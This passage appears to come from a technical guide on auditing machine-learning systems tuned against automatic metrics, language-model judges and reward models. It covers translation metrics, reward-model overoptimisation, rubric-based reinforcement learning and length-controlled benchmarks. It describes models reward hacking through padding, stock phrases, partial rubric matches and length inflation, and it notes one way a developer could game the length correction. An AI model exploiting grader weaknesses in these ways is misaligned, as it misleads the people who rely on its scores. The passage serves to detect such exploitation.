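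Averages could not show whether COMET scores were too high or chrF scores too low, so Pombal and colleagues compared individual sentences. They first compared greedy translations from a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, as an example of an improvement that COMET had not influenced. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. They then compared the smaller model's greedy translations with its COMET-selected ones. The two metrics still agreed on about 63% of sentences, but about 33% now had a better COMET score and a worse chrF score. Even where chrF had not changed, COMET was almost 2 points higher on average.

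Other evaluators could copy this design. Testing a larger model, or any other improvement made without using the target metric, shows how the two metrics normally move together. If the tuned system's target score rises by more than that relationship predicts, the excess may not reflect better quality. The sentences on which the metrics disagree are also good ones to read first.

Choosing translations by their BLEURT scores also made COMET scores too high relative to chrF, though by less than choosing them by COMET did. COMET and BLEURT scores have a correlation of 0.75 on English-to-Chinese sentences, so BLEURT is a poor check on COMET. chrF penalises unusual wording, but that doesn't fully explain the distortion, because Pombal and colleagues found a similar one when they compared COMET with human scores from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition.

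Replacing specialised metrics with language-model judges did not help. On Chinese to English, selecting translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised their average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, scored these translations slightly better than those from greedy decoding, so an evaluator using it to check Prometheus 2 would have seen a small improvement.

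### Errors common to a family of metrics

Kovacs and colleagues found in 2024 that groups of related metrics can share errors. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro translate each sentence 128 times, in 14 translation directions, and selected the best version with different metrics. Each metric's average score was highest for the translations selected with that metric. Those translations also scored highly on related metrics. Selection with CometKiwi23-XXL, for instance, raised the average score on XCOMET-XXL, which belongs to the same COMET family, from 82.3 to 86.6.

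The bias also appeared between metric families. Selecting translations with MetricX-QE, which is outside the COMET family, raised the XCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 84.4, while chrF fell from 57.2 to 49.3. Kovacs and colleagues asked people to mark the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six translation directions. In these ratings, selection by a single neural metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. For English to Malayalam, raters found the MetricX-QE selections significantly worse, although they had scored significantly better on neural metrics from both families. Only one person rated each passage, but that person rated every version of it, so a rater's harshness or leniency could not favour one method.

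One of their examples shows two metrics sharing an error. In a Chinese text, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting a translation with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a version saying that the seller did not have the item in stock yet. This version was fluent but wrong. Both metrics scored it above the greedy translation, while CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored it lower. XCOMET-XXL is from the same family as those two metrics, but it shared its error with MetricX, which is from a different one. A difference in family is therefore only a rough guide to independence.

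Choosing translations by many metrics together worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidate translations on each metric, including overlap counts, and kept the one with the best average rank. Raters significantly preferred these translations to those from greedy decoding. In the linear model, averaging several metrics cancels their separate errors but leaves any error they all share.

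*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how a shared error affected a whole competition. One entrant, Shy-hunyuan-MT, trained its system using XCOMET-XXL scores and grades from the language model DeepSeek V3, which was given a judging prompt called GEMBA. For most languages, the organisers' automatic ranking combined XCOMET-XL, two other neural metrics, and GEMBA grades from GPT-4.1 and Command A. None of these scores was used in training, but XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and the GEMBA grades came from the same judging method with different models.

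The system ranked first on automatic metrics in every human-evaluated translation direction except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters ranked it lower in most of them, between 8th and 12th for English to Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its training rewards may explain the difference. The automatic scores exaggerated the system's strength, but human raters still ranked it best in 10 directions among entrants that followed the competition's restrictions on training data.

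The largest discrepancy was in English to Egyptian Arabic. Human raters gave the system that came first in the automatic ranking 3.2 points out of 100. They gave GPT-4.1 77.0 points, although its automatic rank score was 6.7, where 1 is best. According to Kocmi and colleagues, systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and quality metrics would probably miss this because their input doesn't specify the target language. The GEMBA prompt did specify it, but that was not enough to correct the combined ranking.

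### Correcting the interfering metric with MintAdjust

If an independent metric is hard to find, an evaluator can try to remove the inflation from the target metric's own score. Pombal and colleagues propose a method for this called MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings. When the target metric is COMET, MintAdjust learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that COMET did not influence. It then predicts COMET scores for the tuned system's translations and uses them in place of the real ones. If a translation's COMET score is higher than its other scores would normally imply, the prediction leaves out much of the excess.

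Pombal and colleagues tested it on a WMT24 system that used COMET for minimum Bayes risk decoding. Automatic metrics had ranked that system first in all 11 translation directions, but human ratings had not. They scored each method on how closely its comparisons between this system and its rivals matched the human ones, including the level of confidence in each comparison, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

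| Method | All rivals | Strongest rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust barely improved on the uncorrected score. Switching to a different neural metric was no better than keeping COMET, and switching to chrF was much worse. One version of MintAdjust reached 0.8656 against all rivals, using only metrics that compare a translation with a human one. But it was the best of 18 versions scored on the same test set, so some of its advantage may come from picking the top scorer. The method is also inherently limited because COMET-based selection of translations inflates many of the other scores it relies on.

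### When the audit metric is wrong

The same evidence can make a real improvement look like exploitation. Before Kovacs and colleagues' study, several others had found that people preferred translations chosen by neural metrics, even though such translations often have lower overlap counts.

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had models of five sizes produce up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest score from the neural metric CometKiwi. Four bilingual raters then scored 50 English-to-Japanese passages per model size, from 0 to 100. The smallest model's average score rose from 45.7 with one candidate to 62.2 with 1,024, and the largest model's rose from 69.4 to 74.6. After selection, the smallest model outscored a single translation from a model nearly five times its size, which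 averaged 60.2. No smaller model outscored a larger one on overlap metrics, so an audit based on them would have missed this result.

Across the six language pairs with plentiful training data, overlap scores peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. The human ratings cannot show whether quality fell too, because raters saw only the results for 1 and 1,024 candidates.

Differences in model fluency may explain why these results differ from Kovacs and colleagues'. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that selecting translations by neural metrics used to help mainly by making them more fluent, and that Gemini was already fluent enough to gain little. In Tan and colleagues' study, the two smallest models gained 17 and 23 points and the two largest only 5 or 6, which fits this explanation. It remains a hypothesis because the studies also used different metrics and selection methods.

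For English to Icelandic, the overlap metrics gave a better warning than the neural metrics. As the number of candidates grew, every neural metric rose steadily, while overlap scores dropped sharply for all but the largest model. The outputs often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents further failures of MetricX and reports that such flaws lead to reward hacking when developers train translation models on the scores.

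If no available metric both tracks quality well and has errors unrelated to the target metric's, an evaluator can use one metric that tracks quality well and another that works very differently from the target metric. Where the two disagree, people should read the outputs and judge their quality.

### Degrees of independence

The options below are ordered roughly from least to most independent of the target metric. The order does not indicate how well each option tracks quality.

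1. A new seed. The evaluator runs the same judge again, or retrains the same reward model on the same data from a different random starting point. This exposes gains that came from random scoring noise. It leaves any error that the model learned from its data.
2. New training data. A model of the same design learns from a separate set of human ratings. Accidents of the original data, such as mislabelled examples, are then unlikely to recur. Errors that come from the model's design or pretraining remain, as do habits common to both groups of raters.
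3. A new model family. The evaluator uses a metric or judge built on a different underlying model, or a panel drawn from several families. The translation results show that this is often not enough, because developers train many metrics on similar data.
4. A different kind of instrument. This could be an overlap count for translations, a hidden test for a program or a count of distinct ideas for an essay. Such measures usually share fewer errors with a neural metric, but many of them capture only part of quality. Adding another instrument of the same kind gains little: chrF and BLEU, another overlap count, have a correlation of 0.94 on English-to-Chinese translations.
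5. People. Human readers can notice problems that no designer thought to measure, such as the wrong variety of Arabic. They are not perfectly independent, because many metrics learn from human ratings and can pick up the same weakness for fluent or confident text. They can also be inconsistent. When several WMT25 raters scored the same English-to-Chinese translations, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.23.

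## Rescoring with reward models and judges that were kept out of the tuning

Human readers are the most independent check on a target metric, but they are too slow and expensive to score every checkpoint. Most audits therefore rescore the outputs with a reward model or judge that was not used in the tuning.

### Gold reward that rises and then falls

The standard experiment on this comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which three OpenAI researchers substituted the scores of one large reward model for human ratings. They used this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score was the target metric, and the experiment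 defined quality as the gold score.

As optimisation got stronger, the target score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the rise in the gold score since the start. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised system's outputs and the original's. To calculate the divergence, take outputs from the optimised system, work out how many times likelier each one is under that system than under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of candidates:

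KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With natural logarithms, 10 candidates give a *d* of 1.2, 1,000 give 2.4 and 60,000 give 3.2.

The coefficient α describes how much quality the optimisation gains per unit of distance, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into that gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would peak at 1.0 with about 150 candidates, and would still be 0.95 with 1,000. An evaluator who tested only a few values of *n* near the peak could easily miss the start of the decline. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). (Choi and colleagues' forecast has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, but their *d* is the divergence itself rather than its square root.)

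The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons improved gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Distance is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves the outputs much further than best-of-n for a similar gain. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the target score, so that plot is a better way to compare them.

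### How much optimisation the preference data can support

The 2022 experiment produced no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose a reward model learns from *M* comparisons, and developers limit the KL divergence to *K*. In a simplified model where the quality of each response is independent and normally distributed, they prove that:

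gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. More optimisation can still help when *K* is the smaller term, but if the data term is smaller, raising *K* cannot raise this ceiling and makes exploitation more likely. The data term grows slowly, because ten times as many comparisons add at most 2.3 to it.

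Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. With the smallest type of reward model, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

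This limits how far an evaluator can rely on an earlier audit, because a number of candidates that was safe with one reward model may be too many for another that learned from fewer comparisons. But the formula gives only an upper bound and does not predict the fall after the peak. The experiments used a model's preferences rather than people's, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model.

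### Measuring judge errors with the exploitation rate

Outside such experiments, evaluators have no gold score, so they have to use a held-out judge or a panel of them as an imperfect substitute.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) gives the most detailed example. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to answer medical or science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a single judge decided which criteria each answer met. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same.

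A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded answers to 300 test questions per subject at regular checkpoints. The panel used the same rubrics and had no influence on training. To find out how much of the model's progress came from judge errors, the researchers looked only at criteria that the model had just started to meet, according to the training judge:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

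A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. Suppose the model gains credit for four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all three panel members reject the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. If only two members reject it, the rate is zero.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medicine | Exploitation rate, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Exploitation rate, science |
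|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The agreement figures come from answers the model gave before training. They make the weak judge look usable in medicine, where it disagreed with the panel on only about one criterion in six. By the end of training, the panel was rejecting about two-thirds of the new credits. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the original model's small size does not explain the rise.

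A model with a high exploitation rate can still be better than its baseline. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, so most of the real gain remained.

The rate can also rise without any increase in the number of false credits. Once a model has made the easier improvements, it earns fewer genuine new credits, so false ones make up a larger share. A noisy judge adds to this when it withdraws credit for a criterion and later restores it, because the restored credit counts as new each time. Evaluators should therefore report the number of false credits and both reward curves as well as the rate.

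The panel was no more accurate than the strong training judge when both were compared with human experts. The researchers scored agreement with medical and science experts on a separate set of graded answers, giving equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the remaining "exploitation" under the strong judge may therefore be panel error. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because the panel must reject a criterion unanimously, but that rule does not guard against cases where all three members wrongly reject it.

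The study has two other limits. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting, so their intervals leave out variation between runs. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the models in the experiment.

### Confirmation on HealthBench

The researchers also tested the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the responses. This test changed the questions, rubrics and grader at once.

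| Training step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%, but the scores it reports imply 19%). Every later checkpoint scored below the peak, so the decline does not depend on one unlucky result, although picking the highest checkpoint as the peak probably exaggerates the decline's size. With the strong judge, the score stayed close to its peak.

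### Errors that different judges share

The weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the two judges made similar kinds of errors. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups.

| Judge's error | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a requirement that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | The rubric asks for three symptoms and the answer gives two. |
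| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer recommends a test without giving the required reason. |
| Accepts a related point in place of the required one | 29.4% | The rubric asks for a specific claim and the answer only mentions the topic. |

The shares barely changed during training or between subjects, so a second judge is likely to be weak in the same places as the first, even if it makes fewer errors. Since models did the sorting, the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern.

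An evaluator can use these groups to choose which outputs to read. Criteria with several parts are a good place to start, because crediting only one of two required parts was the most common specific error, at 32.9% of the total. Splitting these criteria into separate ones before training might prevent some errors, though the researchers did not test this.

### The self-internalization gap

Grading every checkpoint with three large models is expensive. The same study proposes a cheaper signal that comes from the model in training. At each checkpoint, the model answers the questions with the rubric in its prompt. The software then calculates how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

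self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the model can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. Even before training, the model met most medical criteria when it could see them, with an average panel score of 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. The answers written with the rubric are therefore a good target for the model, at least as the rubric defines quality.

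In all four runs, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end, so under the weak judge it gave no useful signal to stop. The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97 in every run, but the timing of the peaks is more informative, because any two measures that rise and then level off will correlate strongly.

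The gap can help in deciding when to stop training or when to pay for a full panel. Computing it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial systems do not provide. It also cannot reveal a problem with the rubric, because the target answers were written to satisfy that rubric.

### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge applies the rubric more accurately, but the rubric may omit important things. To look for such omissions, the researchers had the three panel models compare the trained medical model with the original twice, once using the rubrics and once by rating each answer from 1 to 7 on several general qualities, without a rubric. The trained model came from the run with the strong judge, where judge errors were less common.

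Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the 500 prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings were:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

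Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria that reward content to meeting 42.5%, but from 51.6% to 49.6% of those that check for problems. Adding more material was an easy way to score well, and the answers became much longer.

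This model would have passed an audit that swapped the judge but kept the rubric, so an evaluator needs at least one comparison without the rubric.

The comparison without rubrics has its own bias, because the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it may have increased the preference for the original model. No people made the same comparison, so it is unclear how strongly patients or doctors would share that preference.

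The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where criteria for errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating without rubrics fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, and judges preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner on both comparisons. More balanced rubrics may explain the difference, but HealthBench also uses different questions. Testing this explanation would require changing the balance of the rubrics and retraining the model.

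Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one still helped. In GPT-5.4's ratings without rubrics, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

### The overclaim fraction

*Rubric Dropout* uses a simpler measure of judge error, the *overclaim fraction*. This is the share of all rubric criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, it includes criteria the model already had credit for, so it describes the current outputs rather than the latest changes. It also needs only one extra judge, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.6.

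In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The overclaim fraction averaged 40.4% between steps 400 and 600. It was higher for smaller models trained the same way, at 47.1% with 4 billion parameters and 57.6% with 1.7 billion.

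These levels are hard to interpret on their own, because the stronger judge may be harsher. The researchers therefore rely on whether each score rises or falls over time, since a fixed difference in strictness cannot make one fall while the other rises. But the stronger judge's errors could change as the answers change, so a fall in its score still needs checking against the outputs. In the science run, its score fell by more than 20 points, but all the late answers had reached the length limit, so some of the fall may come from answers that were cut off.

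The study also tried to reduce the problem by leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was a reliable source of reward. In science, leaving out about half reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's average overclaim fraction from 37.3% to 29.5% and raised the stronger judge's score from 50.4% to 57.4%. The changes in medicine were smaller: overclaiming fell from 40.4% to 37.2%, and the stronger judge's score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Because the stronger judge was kept out of training and its scores also rose, the drop in overclaiming does not simply reflect the training judge giving less credit.

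### Prompts tuned against a judge

Prompt optimisation can exploit a judge too. In the loop where stock phrases raised the pass rate for explanations, Wahi traced the rise to a weakness in the judge that nobody had described to the optimiser. When the judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's, it gave too much weight to certain keywords.

Precision in finding defects did not change, but it is an incomplete audit metric here because a system could explain the same findings better. The original pass rate may also have been too low, since elsewhere in the same report a judge failed a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase. Some of the newly passing explanations may therefore have deserved to pass from the start, and passing them now would correct the score without showing that the system had improved.

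Rescoring the same outputs with another judge can give a more direct check. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses prompts through a series of contests. A judge compares the answers from two prompts, and the software uses the results to decide which prompts to compare next. The same model, Llama 3.3, wrote the prompts, judged the contests and scored the final answers, so the final scores might have been biased towards its own preferences.

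To test this, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from their method and ten from a rival optimiser called SPO. They kept the answers from each prompt and had four other judges score them from 1 to 5 against reference answers.

| Judge | New method | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original judge) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
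| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The new method stayed ahead under every judge, so Llama 3.3's preferences alone do not explain its lead. But it was compared only with SPO, another optimiser, and not with an unoptimised baseline. Both methods choose prompts with a language-model judge, so if they had exploited the same flaw, comparing them would not have revealed it. The rescoring also covered only one type of question.

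A small human check supports the result. Ten people compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them, and on average 87% preferred the answer that Llama 3.3 had scored higher. The check used only 20 examples, all chosen because Llama 3.3 had given the two answers different scores, so it provides little evidence about answers that the judge rated equally.

### Transfer between lenient and strict judges

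Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, did compare optimised prompts with a baseline. They tuned prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions, using feedback from either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. They then scored answers to 2,541 new questions with both judges, on a scale of 0 to 100. Dividing the rise under the other judge by the rise under the tuning judge gives the transferred gain:

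| Model answering | Tuned with lenient judge: rise under lenient, strict | Transferred gain | Tuned with strict judge: rise under strict, lenient | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45, 7.17 | 1.32 | 3.40, 2.31 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20, 3.50 | 0.83 | 2.79, 1.00 | 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51, 3.92 | 0.60 | 4.72, 3.21 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74, 12.06 | 1.79 | 5.97, 5.77 | 0.97 |

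Every prompt improved the scores under both judges. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that prompts tuned with a lenient judge transfer better. This holds for all four models when measured in points, but for only three when measured by transferred gain. Converting the rises to standard deviations narrows the differences but doesn't change which direction does better.

The comparison between directions also changes both the judge that guided the tuning and the judge that scored the result. Holding the scoring judge fixed is more informative. Prompts tuned with the lenient judge beat those tuned with the strict judge for three of the four models when the strict judge scored them, and for all four when the lenient judge did. This suggests that feedback from the strict judge mostly produced worse prompts, rather than prompts that exploited that judge.

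The prompts support this reading. Feedback from the strict judge led to narrow rules about points in particular questions, such as the tax treatment of one type of partnership, which are a sign of overfitting, while feedback from the lenient judge led to general ways of organising a legal answer. However, each combination had only one optimisation run, so chance may explain part of the difference between judges.

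To check whether the answers had improved, the researchers read those for ten of the questions with the largest gains. The new answers contained more detailed and plausible legal analysis, but all were longer than the originals. The judges sometimes noted the wordiness without lowering the score, so a shared preference for length could have raised both scores. Reading the answers with the largest gains is a good way to look for exploitation, but a random sample would better show the typical change.

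### Unseen reward models for generated images

Image generation has many reward models, and they measure noticeably different things. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, separately and in combination. These included HPS, a model of human preferences, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the image contains what the prompt asks for. Throughout training, they also scored the images with reward models they had not used as rewards.

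Each reward mostly improved scores of its own kind. Training with the object detector raised the detector's score but lowered scores for human preference and visual appeal. Training with HPS did the opposite and made the images too colourful to look realistic. Scores from three reward models not used in training, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently in any run. Combining HPS with the detector made the gains steadier but did not remove the problem.

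All the trained models also produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and extra limbs. To test whether existing reward models could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one faulty image for the same prompt. They measured how often each reward model scored the clean image higher, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

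| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| HPS | 53% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| MANIQA | 39% |

An evaluator could have kept several of these models out of training and still missed the distorted objects. Two of the models preferred the faulty image more than half the time. Testing candidate audit metrics on a few hundred such pairs before training would be an easy way to find this weakness, provided the evaluator already knows which fault to look for.

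The images may have improved even though their scores from the unseen reward models did not rise. On WISE, a separate benchmark, every trained model beat the original. Training with HPS raised the realism score from 0.355 to 0.452 and the score for matching the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296. When the researchers added a new reward that penalised distorted objects, realism rose to 0.576, while the score for visual appeal fell from 0.612 to 0.547. The original training probably produced some real improvement along with the distortions, and the flat scores from three unseen reward models were not enough to separate the two.

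## Counting structural properties of the outputs

A second overall score can contradict the first without showing what changed in the outputs. *Structural measures* help show this. They are properties that software counts from the text by a fixed procedure, such as its length or how much of it repeats. Counting takes little enough compute to cover every output from every checkpoint, and the same text always gives the same number. A word count is also unaffected by a confident tone, which can sway a judge.

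No count measures quality by itself, and poor outputs can have acceptable values on every count. An evaluator should therefore calculate several counts and use large changes from the baseline to decide what to examine.

| Property | Exploitation that a change can reveal | How poor output can still look fine |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding for a judge that favours long answers | Cutting useful content along with the padding |
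| Headings, bold text and lists | Layout that makes the same content look more thorough | Plain text that is wrong or empty |
| Repetition | Loops and stock phrases that the metric rewards | Making the same point again in new words |
| Copying from the input | Lifting source text to look accurate or relevant | Light paraphrase, or invented content |
| Number of factual claims | Adding facts that a judge credits without checking | Claims that are false or beside the point |
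| Number of distinct ideas | Falling back on a few high-scoring answers | Long lists of weak or incoherent ideas |

Repetition across outputs is easy to overlook because each output can look reasonable on its own. A list of the word sequences that became much more common after tuning would probably have exposed the stock phrases in Wahi's compliance loop.

Copying and repetition can share one formula. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, use it to compare creative responses with one another. It looks for runs of *L* consecutive words that also appear in a reference text:

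copied share = words inside a matching run of *L* words ÷ all words in the output

They average the result over every *L* from 5 to 12 and report one minus the average as a measure of uniqueness. The reference text would be the prompt or source document for detecting copying from the input, and the system's other outputs for detecting stock phrases.

If a 20-word summary contains 8 consecutive words from the article, the copied share is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 for run lengths of 5 to 8 and zero for 9 to 12, so the average is 0.2. Changing the fourth of those 8 words leaves runs of only 3 and 4 words, and the measure falls to zero. A low value therefore rules out long verbatim passages but not close paraphrase.

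Factual claims are harder to count, because someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The count is still useful because judges can mistake a more informative answer for a more accurate one. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges chose between answers to questions about images. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, but did only slightly better than guessing when that share rose to 50%. If the number of claims rises after tuning, the evaluator should check a sample of the added ones, since rubric training made the medical model's answers more complete but less accurate.

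### Removing the effect of length

An evaluator can estimate how much of a judge's preference comes from the length of the answers. The best-known method is in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline model's answers, and the score is the model's average probability of winning.

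The method first fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of winning = logistic(model + φ × tanh(*D*/*s*) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. The model term represents the model's advantage over the baseline apart from length. *D* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The formula uses tanh, which levels off at 1, because extra words matter less once an answer is much longer. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions.

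The second step sets *D* to zero and recalculates the probability. In an invented example, the model term is 0.2, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the predicted probability of winning is logistic(0.96), or 72%. Setting *D* to zero removes the length term and lowers the probability to logistic(0.2), or 55%.

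Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models for concise or detailed answers:

| Model | Win rate: concise, standard, detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the gap between concise and detailed answers for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, the gap shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1. Either the correction was incomplete or the concise answers left out something useful, and we can't tell which from the win rates.

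Length control also brought the benchmark's ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for a difference is modest (p = 0.07).

A developer could exploit the length correction by truncating a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The model's losses would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length and restore some of the lost wins. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

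If nearly all of a system's answers are much longer after tuning, the length term is close to φ for every item, and the regression cannot separate it from the model term. Asking both versions of the system for answers of several lengths would vary the length term and make the two easier to separate.

This regression is still used, as in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies it to newly trained models. Leaderboards have extended the idea to other features and to human votes. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, added length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression behind its ranking. LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example of this style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting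 and the time an answer takes to load.

### When longer answers are better

Controlling for length can hide a real improvement. If a new prompt makes a system answer all three parts of a question instead of two, the answers become both longer and better, and controlling for length may remove some of the measured gain in quality.

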